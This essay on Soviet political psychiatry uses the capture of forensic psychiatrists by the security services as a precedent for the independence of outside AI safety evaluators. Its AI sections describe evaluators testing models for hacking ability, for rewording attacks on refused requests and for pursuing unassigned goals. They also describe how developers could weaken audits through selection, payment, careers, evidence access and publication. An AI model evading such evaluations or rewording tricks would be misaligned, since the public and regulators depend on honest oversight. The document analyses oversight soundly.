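# Soviet political psychiatry as a precedent for the independence of AI safety evaluators

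## Who assessed whom in the Soviet and AI cases

Soviet political psychiatry used psychiatric diagnosis to detain people for their opinions. The practice became systematic around 1960. In *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR*, van Voren (2011) reports that psychiatrists had declared many well-known dissidents mentally ill by the end of the 1960s, and puts the number of dissenters hospitalized for political reasons in the thousands. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the abuse in 1977. In 1983 its Soviet member society resigned rather than face almost certain expulsion (*Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*, 1990).

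Companies that build the most capable AI models let outside organisations test those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and governments, customers and the public rely on the results. This raises a question of dependence similar to the one in Soviet psychiatry, which left a long record of what can happen when experts depend on someone with a stake in their findings.

An *assessor* here means a person or body whose verdict others rely on, such as a forensic psychiatrist, a financial auditor or a model evaluator. An *interested party* is whoever gains from a particular verdict. *Capture* is a lasting dependence that biases an assessor's verdicts in favour of the interested party, with or without explicit orders. Dependence alone is not capture, since a dependent assessor may still report accurately.

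### From arrest to detention

Relatives or police could have a Soviet citizen committed to an ordinary psychiatric hospital without going to court, or a criminal case could end in compulsory treatment. Most of the well-known political cases went through criminal proceedings, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*.

Such a case began with an arrest on a political charge. Each Soviet republic had its own criminal code, and the literature usually cites article numbers from the Russian one. Article 70 covered "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", and Article 190-1 covered spreading knowingly false statements that defamed the Soviet state and social system. The KGB (the Soviet security service) and the procuracy (the state prosecution service) handled these cases and sent prisoners for psychiatric examination. The Serbsky Institute, a forensic psychiatry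 institute in Moscow, examined most well-known dissidents. An associate of the institute later counted 309 people whom its Fourth Department had received on Article 70 charges since 1961, and 61 on Article 190-1 charges. Van Voren notes that the true figures may be higher because the authorities also charged political prisoners with offences such as hooliganism.

Health Ministry instructions from 1954 governed the examination. The National Institute of Mental Health's *The First U.S. Mission on Mental Health to the U.S.S.R* (1969), the report of seven Americans who toured Soviet institutions in 1967, reprints them in translation. Investigators or a court requested the examination, and investigators and prosecutors could attend it. The commission normally consisted of three psychiatrists. When the examination took place in a hospital, they had thirty days to complete it and could extend that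 period. In exceptional cases they could reach a conclusion from the file without seeing the prisoner. The members signed one report and were equally responsible for it, but a psychiatrist who disagreed could refuse to sign and attach a dissenting opinion. Local commissions could pass particularly complex cases to the Serbsky.

Two case reports that the Serbsky gave the American visitors show how commissions assessed people accused of ordinary crimes. One man, accused of murdering his wife, daughter and mother-in-law, said a witch haunted the family home. The commission attributed this to superstition, found no psychosis and held him responsible. Another, accused of trying to kill his wife, had a history of hallucinations and three stays in a mental hospital. The commission diagnosed schizophrenia and held him not responsible. The visitors described no political cases, so their report is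 good evidence of the rules and routine but weak evidence of how psychiatrists treated dissidents.

The commission assessed non-responsibility, which some translators call "non-imputability". Under Article 11 of the federal principles of criminal law, which the republics copied almost word for word, a person was not criminally responsible if mental illness had left him unable to account for his actions or control them at the time of the act. A second provision covered people who fell ill between the act and the sentence. They were not punished while ill but could be after they recovered. Human Rights Watch describes the finding as unfitness to stand trial, which is closer to the second provision than to the first. The distinction matters because a psychiatrist who found a dissident non-responsible under the first provision was attributing the leaflet or petition itself to illness.

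In the Soviet political cases, a finding of insanity suited the prosecution, whereas in an ordinary murder trial it usually helps the defence. Investigators did not have to prove a case in open court, doctors could control the prisoner's behaviour with drugs, and the detention had no fixed end.

The court made the formal decision and could reject the psychiatrists' report or order a new examination. This power dated from the 1930s, when the authorities took the final decision away from psychiatrists and told them to pay more attention to the needs of the legal order. The share of "psychopaths" whom the Serbsky found non-responsible fell from 46.5% in 1922 to 12% by 1945, according to figures that the National Institute of Mental Health takes from the legal scholar Harold Berman. The law had changed too, so the fall does not prove improper pressure, but the Serbsky's findings did change with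 official policy well before the dissident cases.

By 1967 the courts' power over the report was largely nominal. The American visitors had the impression that judges disregarded psychiatrists only in the most exceptional circumstances. Soviet jurists could show them one recent reversal, in a case of a drunken stabbing. Defendants were in no position to contest the report themselves. In 1989 another American delegation questioned patients about their trials. Human Rights Watch reports that all but one said the court had tried them in their absence, and that none had received the experts' findings.

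A court that found a defendant non-responsible could order compulsory treatment in an ordinary hospital or, if it considered the defendant especially dangerous, in a maximum-security *special psychiatric hospital*. The 1967 visitors heard that relatively few non-responsible prisoners went to prison-system hospitals. But the 1989 delegation concluded that courts almost automatically treated a political defendant's breach of the political articles as a special danger to society, and so as grounds for a special hospital.

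The order set no limit on the length of detention. A commission reviewed each patient every six months, and according to the 1989 delegation the review usually took less than ten minutes. Sources disagree on who could end the detention. The Americans who visited in 1967 understood that doctors could discharge a patient without a court. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Psychiatric hospitals, special*, the commission only recommended release, and a court then considered it. The encyclopedia is the safer guide to the political cases because its account deals specifically with the special hospitals, which the 1967 visitors never saw.

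### Which body answered for each step

The special hospitals belonged to the interior ministry, the MVD, which also ran the prisons and labour camps. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, their directors, department heads and many of their psychiatrists were MVD officers. Popular accounts often mistakenly call them KGB hospitals, but the KGB's role was to investigate and refer people. *Soviet Straitjacket Psychiatry* (1990) records that the reforms that began in January 1988 included an order moving the special hospitals to the Health Ministry. The move was incomplete in July 1989, when Reddaway told a US commission that the MVD still employed the key staff, directly or indirectly (*The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, 1989).

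In the years when the political use of psychiatry took hold, the Serbsky Institute formally answered to the Health Ministry. The 1954 instructions give its full title as an institute "of the Ministry of Health of the USSR", and the ministry used the institute to direct the methods of forensic psychiatry across the country.

A political prisoner passed from the KGB or the procuracy to psychiatrists of the Health Ministry, then to a court, and then to the MVD. The MVD employed the psychiatrists who reviewed the detention every six months, but not those who had made the original diagnosis. Archives and testimony are better evidence than this formal chain for judging whether the examiners could defy the KGB in practice.

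### What a third-party AI evaluator does

In the AI case, a *developer* is a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. In a typical test, the evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the results. The evaluator may be checking whether the model can break into a computer system, whether it will give dangerous instructions if a user rewords a refused request, or whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it.

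*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader kind of assessment, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so the paper is partly an argument for expanding their own profession, though it describes present practice unfavourably.

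Before release, an outsider can test a model only if the developer provides access, usually under a private contract. After release, anyone who can use the product can test it. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public products and information, which seldom reveal enough to support firm conclusions. They also want assessments after serious incidents, checks on models that a company uses only internally, and continuous monitoring, because a change to a system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

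The developer sees the results of the work it allows. Outsiders may learn of them from the evaluator's report or from the *system card*, the developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release. Under the auditing proposal, company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive full reports, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

| | Soviet political case | Third-party AI evaluation |
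|---|---|---|
| Who or what the assessor examines | A prisoner | A developer's model or safety practices |
| Who initiates the assessment | Investigators or a court | Often the developer, if the work needs private access |
| Interested party | The security organs | The developer |
| Verdict that suits the interested party | The prisoner is ill and not responsible | The model is safe enough to release or keep in use |
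| Who relies on the verdict | The court | Users, investors, insurers and governments |

Soviet psychiatrists assessed prisoners on behalf of the state, which had a stake in the verdict, and the prisoners had no power over the psychiatrists. An AI evaluator may depend on the company whose product it assesses, since that company can offer it future work or turn it away.

### Five means of control

An interested party can influence an assessor by selecting them, paying them, affecting their career, or controlling their access to evidence or the publication of their findings. The written rules of the Soviet system and the present arrangements for AI evaluation leave room for all five.

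*Selection* is the power to decide who assesses. Soviet health authorities appointed the commissions, but investigators could ask for a new commission if they found a report unclear or incomplete, or if the experts disagreed. Defendants had a formal right to choose a psychiatrist for the first examination, but according to Human Rights Watch, nobody ever offered them the choice. A developer that chooses which evaluators to admit can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

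Many Soviet psychiatrists told the American visitors in 1967 that they were impartial because the state employed them, and not the patient or anyone else with a vested interest in the case. The visitors answered that the state also paid the psychiatrists in most American criminal cases, and that Americans did not regard them as infallible. The Soviet argument is reasonable in a trial for theft, where the state has little reason to prefer illness to guilt. It fails when the charge is slander of the state, because the employer is then an interested party. The conflict of interest is more direct in AI, where the company being assessed may pay the assessor. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and for urgent work on other ways to pay for assessments.

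An interested party can influence an assessor's *career* through appointments, promotion, punishment and the prospect of a later job, which gives it a hold over the assessor that can outlast any single case. The Communist Party assigned all top Soviet health officials to their posts, and psychiatrists in the special hospitals held ranks in the MVD. The AI auditing proposal includes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

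*Access to evidence* affects what an assessor can conclude. A Soviet expert needed the investigators' permission to study the circumstances of a case, and the life history in the report came mostly from other agencies. An expert who found the material inadequate could decline to reach a conclusion, but had to explain the refusal in writing. AI evaluators likewise depend on developers for evidence about a model's internal workings, its training and the company's decisions. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

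Others can check an evaluator's verdict only if it is published. The 1954 instructions allowed Soviet experts to give their findings only to investigators and courts, and made disclosure to anyone else punishable under the criminal code. Medical privacy is an ordinary reason for such a rule, and AI developers also have legitimate secrets. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence what evaluators publish from work that draws on non-public information, and outsiders can rarely tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

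## What archives and testimony show about control of Soviet psychiatric verdicts

Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident whom the Serbsky Institute declared insane in 1963, searched the Communist Party's archives in 1992 for proof that the political use of psychiatry was deliberate policy. He writes in *Deportation or the Madhouse (part two)* that no papers were harder to find. The papers he found show the KGB and the party leadership deciding what to do about the mentally ill in general and about a few well-known dissidents. They do not show how the doctors who signed the verdicts learned which verdict was wanted. The evidence for that comes mostly from dissidents, psychiatrists who refused to cooperate, and a few insiders who talked later.

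### Andropov's letter of January 1970

On 19 January 1970, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov sent the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, a report from his regional chief in Krasnodar, Major-General Smorodinsky. The Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of Psychiatry, Krasnodar KGB report* (2016) translates Andropov's message and the report. Smorodinsky wrote that more than 180 mentally ill people had come to the KGB's attention in two years, and he listed murderers and dissenters together. One man had beheaded his ten-year-old son. Others had tried to enter the American embassy, written "slanderous" letters to officials, or proposed councils to oversee the Politburo. Smorodinsky counted 55,800 mentally ill people in the region and called 700 of them dangerous. The regional health department thought that 11,000 to 12,000 people needed hospital treatment, but it had 3,785 suitable beds.

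Andropov added that the situation was similar in other parts of the country. He asked the Politburo to have the Health Ministry, the KGB and the MVD propose ways to detect, register and "in certain cases" isolate the mentally ill. The Politburo agreed three days later.

Bukovsky reads this as a plan for a "psychiatric Gulag". He multiplies the Krasnodar figures by about a hundred regions and gets 70,000 dangerous patients and 1.2 million people in need of a hospital bed. But he also argues that Andropov picked Krasnodar because its coast, close to Turkey, attracted people trying to escape the country, which makes the region a poor basis for a national estimate. The health department's estimate also covered all psychiatric patients and was not a count of dissidents.

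The hospital-building programme predated the letter. A decree of July 1968 had already called for at least 125 new psychiatric hospitals by 1975, and the economic plan for 1971–75 provided for 114, with 43,800 beds. There was a real shortage of beds. In February 1972 a Central Committee department reported that patients in many hospitals were sleeping two to a bed or on the floor. The letter is better evidence that the head of the KGB treated some political acts as signs of dangerous illness and wanted a part in deciding how the health authorities responded.

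In the 1970 papers, Andropov asked three bodies for joint proposals and did not ask for hospitals run by the KGB. The construction plan that Bukovsky quotes from the 1972 follow-up refers simply to psychiatric hospitals, and the special hospitals stayed with the MVD. Some popular histories hold that Andropov had proposed a network of KGB psychiatric hospitals in April 1969. He may have made an earlier proposal, but nothing in the later decisions suggests that the party adopted it.

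### The numbers

F. V. Kondratiev, a Serbsky Institute associate, counted the Fourth Department's 370 political cases for a volume marking the institute's 75th anniversary. He counted examinations, not findings of insanity. His figures also leave out people examined only by a local commission, and probably those charged under the codes of other republics.

At a meeting in Berlin in April 1976, the KGB told the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that arrests for slandering the state or for anti-Soviet propaganda had fallen from 124 in 1973 to 89 in 1974, and that half of "these people" were mentally ill, according to the Stasi record quoted by van Voren. The KGB presented the fall in arrests as evidence that Soviet society was becoming more stable. "Half" could mean half of the 1974 total, about 45 people, or half of both years' total, about 107. It is a round number from an organisation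 that was presenting its successes to an ally, and the quoted passage does not include who made the diagnoses or how many of the people went to hospital.

If the KGB's figure is roughly right, psychiatrists were routinely finding illness in political prisoners by the mid-1970s. At 45 people a year, Kondratiev's total of 370 would take about eight years to reach, but his count covers 1961 to 1996. Either commissions elsewhere examined many of the accused, or the KGB exaggerated.

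Neither figure includes people the authorities never charged. The International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry, a campaign group, collected the names and case details of more than a thousand victims, and in 1990 it published a biographical dictionary of 340 victims and more than 250 psychiatrists. Van Voren believes that a much larger group, whose names the dissident movement did not know, spent shorter periods in hospital after complaining to officials or quarrelling with local authorities.

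### Lunts and the Fourth Department

According to van Voren, the Serbsky had once been relatively humane, and prisoners had seen a psychiatric ward as a refuge from the labour camps. He writes that the atmosphere changed almost overnight when Daniil Lunts became head of the Fourth Department. Sources disagree on when Lunts took over. *Dissenters declared mentally ill, July 1969* (1969), from the dissidents' underground bulletin, the Chronicle of Current Events, has him in charge by the early 1950s. *Psychiatrists as Agents of the Soviet Minds* (Wijnands, 2022) gives 1960, following a 1977 book by the psychiatrist Sidney Bloch and the political scientist Peter Reddaway.

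Popular accounts often credit Lunts with a high rank in the interior ministry, but the evidence is thin. The Chronicle called him "Professor" and gave no rank, although the same item described officers' shoulder-straps under the white coats of the special hospitals' doctors. Its writers had good reason to mention a rank if they knew of one. Viktor Nekipelov, a dissident who was examined at the Serbsky, suspected that Lunts had ties to the KGB but could not confirm it. Lunts's institute answered to the Health Ministry, and his record is damaging even if he held no rank.

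The most telling part of that record is a pair of reversed diagnoses. Lunts declared Bukovsky insane in 1963 and sane four years later. He had also once declared Alexei Dobrovolsky insane, but in 1967 Dobrovolsky was found sane and became the only witness whose testimony supported the case against another dissident, Yury Galanskov. The Chronicle concluded that the KGB made each decision and Lunts only had to put it into medical language. Its writers inferred this from the results and had not seen any orders. People do recover from mental illness, but the prosecution needed Dobrovolsky to be sane.

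The archives give some background to Bukovsky's reversal. In January 1967 the KGB chairman and the chief prosecutor told the Politburo that several people connected with a recent protest in Moscow were mentally ill. They expected criminal charges to cause an outcry and recommended propaganda and warnings. The Politburo passed the matter to three officials. A few months later a court convicted Bukovsky and other protesters, and psychiatrists declared none of them insane. Bukovsky suspects that the leaders considered hospital too soft a punishment, though he admits he can only guess what they said.

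In 1978 Andropov advised against prosecuting the writer Alexander Zinoviev. Acquaintances had reported that Zinoviev had been treated for alcoholism and mental instability, and Andropov wrote that a court might therefore declare him ill at a time when Soviet psychiatry was already under attack abroad. This does not fit well with the idea that the KGB dictated every diagnosis, since Andropov wrote as though psychiatrists and judges might reach an unwelcome finding on their own. He may have wanted a respectable reason for deporting Zinoviev, but the letter would also make sense if psychiatrists had become used to finding political defendants insane without being told to.

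Yakov Landau, who worked at the Serbsky Institute, said on Polish television in 2001 that the security organs expected psychiatrists to do what they asked, and that "we knew what they expected" (van Voren's translation). He was speaking in general terms long after the event, so his remark cannot settle any particular case, but it is valuable because it discredits his own institute. Nekipelov, who was held there as a prisoner, similarly observed that KGB officers often visited or telephoned to discuss the patients in Lunts's section. According to Wijnands's summary, Bloch and Reddaway thought that an ordinary psychiatrist could infer which verdict to give from the fact that the KGB had transferred the case.

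### A telephone call in 1989

In June 1989 the government newspaper *Izvestiya* published the whole chain of command in the case of Yu. I. Sobolev, a former timber-yard director who had spent a year and a half in psychiatric hospitals over three stays. Reddaway retold the story to a US commission two weeks later. Three weeks before the elections of March 1989, the first secretary of a district party committee telephoned a deputy police chief in the Ulyanovsk region. The secretary complained that Sobolev had expressed "undesirable ideas" at a candidate's meeting and wanted him "taken out of circulation". The policeman rang a psychiatrist, V. F. Kamalov, who said he would write an order for hospitalisation.

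Kamalov admitted that he had never seen Sobolev, who was not on the psychiatric register. "What's one to do, if one's given an order?" he asked. The hospital found Sobolev normal, and so did the reporter.

The policeman and the psychiatrist both described what they did themselves, so this is better evidence than most of the dissidents' inferences about the KGB. But the order came from a party official, and the psychiatrist used the civil route into an ordinary hospital, with no criminal charge or Serbsky commission. The press was also freer by then, and political commitments were rarer. The case shows how easily a local official could have someone committed, but not how the KGB dealt with Lunts twenty years earlier.

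### Employers, careers and higher institutions

The chain of command was most direct in the MVD's special hospitals. The Chronicle reported that the ministry supplied the orderlies and many of the doctors, and that convicted criminals worked as nurses. The staff could keep a diagnosis in force. According to the Chronicle, patients who refused to admit that they were ill had little hope of release. In memoirs quoted by the Kharkiv human rights group KHPG, Leonid Plyushch, a dissident and former patient, wrote that the KGB made the diagnosis, prescribed the treatment and decided when a prisoner had recovered. Plyushch was better placed to judge who controlled his release than how the commission had reached its diagnosis.

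The staff also tried to control what outsiders learned. When the American delegation visited Kazan in 1989, two young psychiatrists came to its hotel and began to explain what the special hospital had concealed. Reddaway told the US commission that the hospital's deputy director physically ejected them. Patients in two special hospitals told the delegation that they had been warned not to criticise the hospitals.

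The MVD did not employ most other psychiatrists, but van Voren describes three ways in which they depended on the state. Their research depended on loyalty to the authorities. They needed official support to organise their professional lives. The state was also their only employer, since private practice did not exist. He takes this analysis from a manuscript that two psychiatrists from Snezhnevsky's research centre wrote in the mid-1990s. They did not publish it because they feared for their careers, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed.

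According to the manuscript, people who got on well with party officials had the best chance of promotion, and an obedient character helped. One of its two authors recalled the local party office calling to ask that a patient be kept in hospital for another two weeks so that nothing would disturb a Communist festival. The writers found such a request very hard to refuse because it seemed harmless. It required only a short delay and no false diagnosis, but a psychiatrist who agreed let the party decide when a patient could leave.

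Some requests covered many people at once. In 1971 Anatoly Potapov, the director of the psychiatric hospital in Tomsk, told his staff to expect many patients over the November holiday. He said that their papers would have a special mark, that they were suffering from "paranoid schizophrenia", and that the hospital was to accept them all. Someone who heard the speech described it in a Moscow newspaper in 1990. Potapov later became health minister of the Russian republic. In 1980 Andropov told the Central Committee that the KGB, the police and the health authorities were placing mentally ill people with "aggressive intentions" in preventive isolation for the Moscow Olympics.

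The ranking of institutions also made it hard for a psychiatrist to dispute a diagnosis. Soviet mental health institutions were informally ranked, with scientific research institutes at the top, followed by university departments, the hospitals of Moscow and Leningrad, provincial hospitals and local outpatient clinics. Lower institutions had to follow a diagnosis made by a higher one, and colleagues saw a doctor who changed it as attacking the higher institution. The Serbsky was a research institute, so hardly any institution ranked above it.

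Psychiatrists who had to accept the Serbsky's diagnosis could do little more at the six-monthly reviews than judge whether the patient had improved. Their repeated agreement was therefore poor evidence that the first diagnosis was right.

### A respectable diagnosis

Dependence gave psychiatrists a reason to find dissidents ill, and they could justify the diagnoses with the theory of Andrei Snezhnevsky's school. Snezhnevsky directed the Serbsky in 1950–51, edited the country's main psychiatric journal from 1951 and led the Academy of Medical Sciences' psychiatry institute from 1962 until his death in 1987. His school rose partly through politics. In the early 1950s, after Stalin ordered scientists to build on the physiology of Ivan Pavlov, an official session condemned several influential psychiatrists for following Western theories. They admitted their "errors" and promised to conform. Younger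 psychiatrists learned from this that a theoretical disagreement could end a career.

Snezhnevsky held that schizophrenia was much more common than psychiatrists had supposed, because it could have mild symptoms at first and worsen later. Patients with *sluggish schizophrenia* could function almost normally, and the diagnosis could cover people with no psychotic symptoms. Its signs could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and perseverance. His colleague Marat Vartanyan told a Soviet newspaper in 1987 that such a patient might be more intelligent and eloquent than the listener until someone mentioned his favourite subject.

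A dissident could hardly disprove this diagnosis, because psychiatrists counted arguing for political reform as a symptom and considered clear reasoning on other subjects compatible with the illness.

Moscow researchers were studying mild and masked forms of schizophrenia as early as 1924, according to *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies*, so psychiatrists did not invent the idea for use against dissidents. Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“*, traces the concept to international networks of psychiatrists in the early twentieth century and argues that its meaning changed while Soviet psychiatry was isolated.

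Soviet psychiatrists also applied the loose criteria to patients who had nothing to do with politics. In a World Health Organization pilot study published in 1973, a computer program reclassified Moscow's schizophrenia cases as non-psychotic far more often than cases from any other country. Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran analysed 64 Soviet journal articles on schizophrenia from 1978 and 1983 and concluded that the Soviet category included many conditions that doctors elsewhere would probably call depression, anxiety or personality disorder. A psychiatrist who diagnosed a dissident with sluggish schizophrenia could therefore have been applying the same standard he used for his other patients.

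Some of the professional literature was openly political. Semyon Gluzman, a dissident psychiatrist from Kiev, analysed publications by Serbsky staff in the late 1980s. One recommended an ordinary hospital for patients with "delusional ideas of reform" who were not very active and did not act on what they said. By contrast, one patient went to a special hospital because of his "extreme social dangerousness". The choice of hospital thus depended partly on how much trouble the patient might cause. Anatoly Smulevich, a leading researcher on sluggish schizophrenia, told the American delegation in 1989 that 38.1% of all schizophrenics had this form and that its symptoms included "anti-Soviet thinking". *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (Van Voren, 2021) reports that the KGB considered Smulevich a "trusted psychiatrist".

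Several psychiatrists signed each report, but several signatures add little protection when the signatories have the same employer and have learned the same theory. Every trainee psychiatrist had to read the forensic textbook edited by Georgy Morozov, the director of the Serbsky. Snezhnevsky cited the multiple signatures when he defended the system in a 1977 interview with the state news agency. He considered it impossible for a healthy person to end up in a mental hospital.

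### How many psychiatrists knew

The dissidents thought the experts were lying. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Psychiatric Hospitals, January-February 1971* (1971) reports that the Action Group, a dissident organisation, told foreign psychiatrists that the experts' findings revealed "a deliberate lack of integrity". Later writers mostly accept this about a small elite but disagree about the other experts.

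Bloch and Reddaway divided the profession into a core that ran the abuse, a majority that followed, and a few who protested. They thought the average psychiatrist knew very little about the political cases, and that those who knew more usually stayed passive out of habit or fear. These doctors could also tell themselves that a few years in hospital would harm a prisoner less than a labour camp. Harvey Fireside, in a 1979 study of the same practices, put more weight on ideology. He thought that psychiatrists saw opposition to the Soviet system as abnormal because they believed in the system, and that Snezhnevsky sincerely believed his theory was valid science.

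Van Voren, who has campaigned against the abuse for decades, came to believe that many psychiatrists did not realise they were doing anything unethical. His best example is the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko. In the mid-1990s she took part in a study of sixty former victims and found that colleagues and even friends had signed the original diagnoses. She concluded that the patients had been hospitalised for non-medical reasons, but also that she could have written the diagnoses herself. Van Voren suggests that doctors like her saw illness as a natural explanation for why someone would give up career, family and happiness for an idea.

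*Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* (Kosenko and Steger, 2023) discusses a 1974 article by the British psychiatrist John Wing. Wing would not have diagnosed any mental disorder in people confined only for devising alternatives to Marxism, but he asked whether someone with slowly developing schizophrenia was responsible for an act likely to bring at least three years in a labour camp. On that reasoning, the state could make a protest look more irrational by increasing the penalty for it.

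The historian Garret McDonald looks for the origins of this sincerity in the decades around the revolution. Russian psychiatrists had resented the tsar's use of asylums to detain people he considered dangerous, and the Bolsheviks promised to let the experts decide. By the 1920s some psychiatrists wanted to isolate "enemies of society" to heal or re-educate them. McDonald argues that historians should explain why the system was credible to the people who worked in it, rather than simply dismiss it as political abuse. But his evidence comes from the early Soviet period, so while it can explain how the profession acquired its sense of mission, it doesn't show what Lunts believed in 1967.

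Kosenko and Steger object to the word "abuse" for another reason. They think it makes psychiatrists sound like passive instruments, and they prefer "politicization" because it also covers the doctors' active role.

Opinions differ most about Snezhnevsky. The two psychiatrists from his centre called him a talented scientist and an "amoral politician" who gave the authorities what they demanded to keep his position and continue his research. They did not consider him the architect of the repression. Van Voren adds that Snezhnevsky was more than a bystander, since he took part in some examinations of dissidents himself.

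Landau's admission and the convenient reversals are strong evidence of knowing complicity in the Serbsky's political department. There is only weak evidence that the profession as a whole was knowingly complicit, and Korotenko's account suggests it was not. Sincere and cynical psychiatrists could still reach the same verdicts because they used the same diagnosis and worked for the same employer, so the KGB did not need to corrupt each of them. An assessor's honesty is therefore not enough to show that the assessor is free of capture.

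### What happened to those who objected

Some psychiatrists avoided taking part but did not protest. When Anatoly Koryagin was a young psychiatrist in Siberia in the early 1960s, the KGB, prosecutors and interior ministry officers put pressure on him, telling him what illness a person had and treating the examination as a tedious formality. He refused to make such judgements alone and demanded that a panel examine the person. He recalled that many colleagues gave in. Reddaway maintained that many others in Kamalov's position had found ways to stay out of such cases "without doing anything heroic".

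Public criticism was far more dangerous. Gluzman was sentenced to seven years in a strict-regime camp and three years of internal exile for protesting the misuse of psychiatry. Bloch, Reddaway and Fireside believed that the authorities intended this sentence to deter other psychiatrists. Koryagin joined the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes, which dissidents had founded in Moscow in 1977, and examined people at risk of commitment. He was sentenced to fourteen years of camp and exile and served six.

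These few cases suggest that a psychiatrist could often refuse a single request and keep his freedom, but not if he told the public what he had refused to do. The comparison is rough, because quiet refusals seldom left a record and nobody knows how many damaged a career.

The KGB also had a plan, dated December 1975, to counter foreign criticism of Soviet psychiatry. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied files, recorded it in his notes. The Wilson Center's *Practicing Psychiatry for Political Purposes* (2007) summarises them. KGB officials organised conferences and exchanges with foreign doctors, and told a trusted agent code-named "Professor" to collect material on psychiatric abuse in capitalist countries.

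In January 1953 Sergei Pisarev, a party official, asked Stalin to have someone re-examine the "Doctors' Plot", a fabricated case against mostly Jewish doctors. The police arrested him on 5 March, the day Stalin died, and he spent eighteen months in the Leningrad prison psychiatric hospital. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Samizdat update, April 1970* (1970) records that the Serbsky diagnosed schizophrenia and the hospital's own board confirmed the diagnosis three times. In 1956 the Supreme Court cleared Pisarev. After the political case against him had collapsed, the Gannushkin, another Moscow research institute in the same top tier as the Serbsky, found him in perfect mental health.

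Pisarev campaigned against the Serbsky after his release. In response, the Central Committee set up an inquiry, which concluded that political abuse of psychiatry was taking place. According to van Voren, the report was shelved and the party took no action. By 1970 Pisarev's case was circulating again in underground literature, alongside a letter warning the Academy of Medical Sciences that psychiatrists were repeating the same mistakes.

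## What re-examinations and later reforms showed

The psychiatrists who cleared Sergei Pisarev did so only after the political case against him had collapsed, and they worked for the same state as those who had declared him ill. A second examination is a better test of a diagnosis when the security services have no say in who does it. Dissident psychiatrists, American doctors and finally a US government delegation did such examinations between the late 1970s and 1989. Nearly all the people they examined were already suspected victims, so the results can show that particular diagnoses were wrong but not what share of all political patients were healthy.

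### Four examinations of General Grigorenko

Pyotr Grigorenko, a major general, headed the cybernetics department of a Moscow military academy. He lost the post after calling for more democratic party rules at a party conference, and later founded an underground group, the Union for the Revival of Leninism. After his arrest in 1964, the Serbsky Institute examined him and found him mentally ill. He left hospital after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power. In 1969 he flew to Tashkent to testify for the defence at a trial of Crimean Tatar activists, and the authorities arrested him again. A psychiatric commission in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then moved him to the Serbsky, which again found him ill, and he was not freed until 1974.

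The Serbsky had diagnosed Grigorenko with a paranoid condition centred on ideas of reforming society, possibly made worse by hardening of the arteries. In 1977 he got a visa to visit his son in New York, and within months the Soviet government revoked his citizenship. He asked American psychiatrists for another opinion. One of them, Walter Reich, described the re-examination in a 1979 magazine article, which the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (1984) reprints.

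Reich, Alan Stone of Harvard and Lawrence Kolb of Columbia told Grigorenko beforehand that they would publish their findings even if they harmed him, and he consented in writing. They interviewed him separately, for about eight hours in all, and recorded the interviews. Boris Zoubok, a psychiatrist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, interpreted. Three other Russian speakers checked the tapes in case the Soviet side accused Zoubok of distorting the answers. Other specialists gave Grigorenko personality tests, a neurological examination and an eight-hour set of tests for brain damage. Researchers in New York also compared his interviews with standard diagnostic criteria.

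None of the Americans who examined Grigorenko found mental illness, and nothing in his history suggested that he had been ill before. He had had a small stroke, but it had not affected his thinking. Reich recognised Grigorenko's character in the Soviet reports but saw no sign of the illness they described. The Americans saw perseverance and devotion to a cause where the Serbsky psychiatrists had seen obsession and recklessness. Grigorenko said that the Soviet psychiatrists' main evidence of illness was that he had founded an organisation he knew would fail. He had expected to be shot for it, but hoped that it would awaken something in other people.

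The Tashkent finding is stronger evidence than the American one. The Tashkent psychiatrists had trained in the Soviet system, examined Grigorenko at the time of the alleged illness and had nothing to gain from clearing him. The Americans examined him about ten years after the second Serbsky diagnosis and knew which result would embarrass the Soviet Union. They also had to look for paranoia in a man whom the KGB really had followed. According to Human Rights Watch, Yury Popov, a physician and parliamentary deputy, wrote in a Moscow newspaper in January 1990 that he too would pronounce Grigorenko sane based on his records.

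The authorities could take the prisoner to another commission, and the later verdict prevailed, so they did not need to make the Tashkent psychiatrists change their minds.

### Koryagin's cases and the Ukrainian study

Anatoly Koryagin saw the same method used on a smaller scale in 1977, when he was deputy head doctor of a clinic in the Siberian town of Kyzyl. He examined an army major who had threatened suicide after an argument with his superiors, and found him sane. Another psychiatrist then supplied the diagnosis the KGB expected, and doctors drugged the major in the hospital where Koryagin worked. The journalist David Satter, a friend of Koryagin's, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1987.

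Koryagin became the consultant to the dissidents' Working Commission in late 1979 and compiled seventeen case histories. The International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry passed them to the World Psychiatric Association's member societies. The people he found sane included a gynaecologist who had tried to swim across the Black Sea to Turkey and a woman who had circulated Lithuanian nationalist leaflets. Another was Alexei Nikitin, a coal miner who had led a workers' protest in Donetsk and spent four years in a special hospital. *The Lancet* published Koryagin's *Unwilling patients* (1981) after his arrest. He wrote from a labour camp, in a letter printed in *The New York Review of Books*, that the court had punished him for examining dissidents and reporting what he found.

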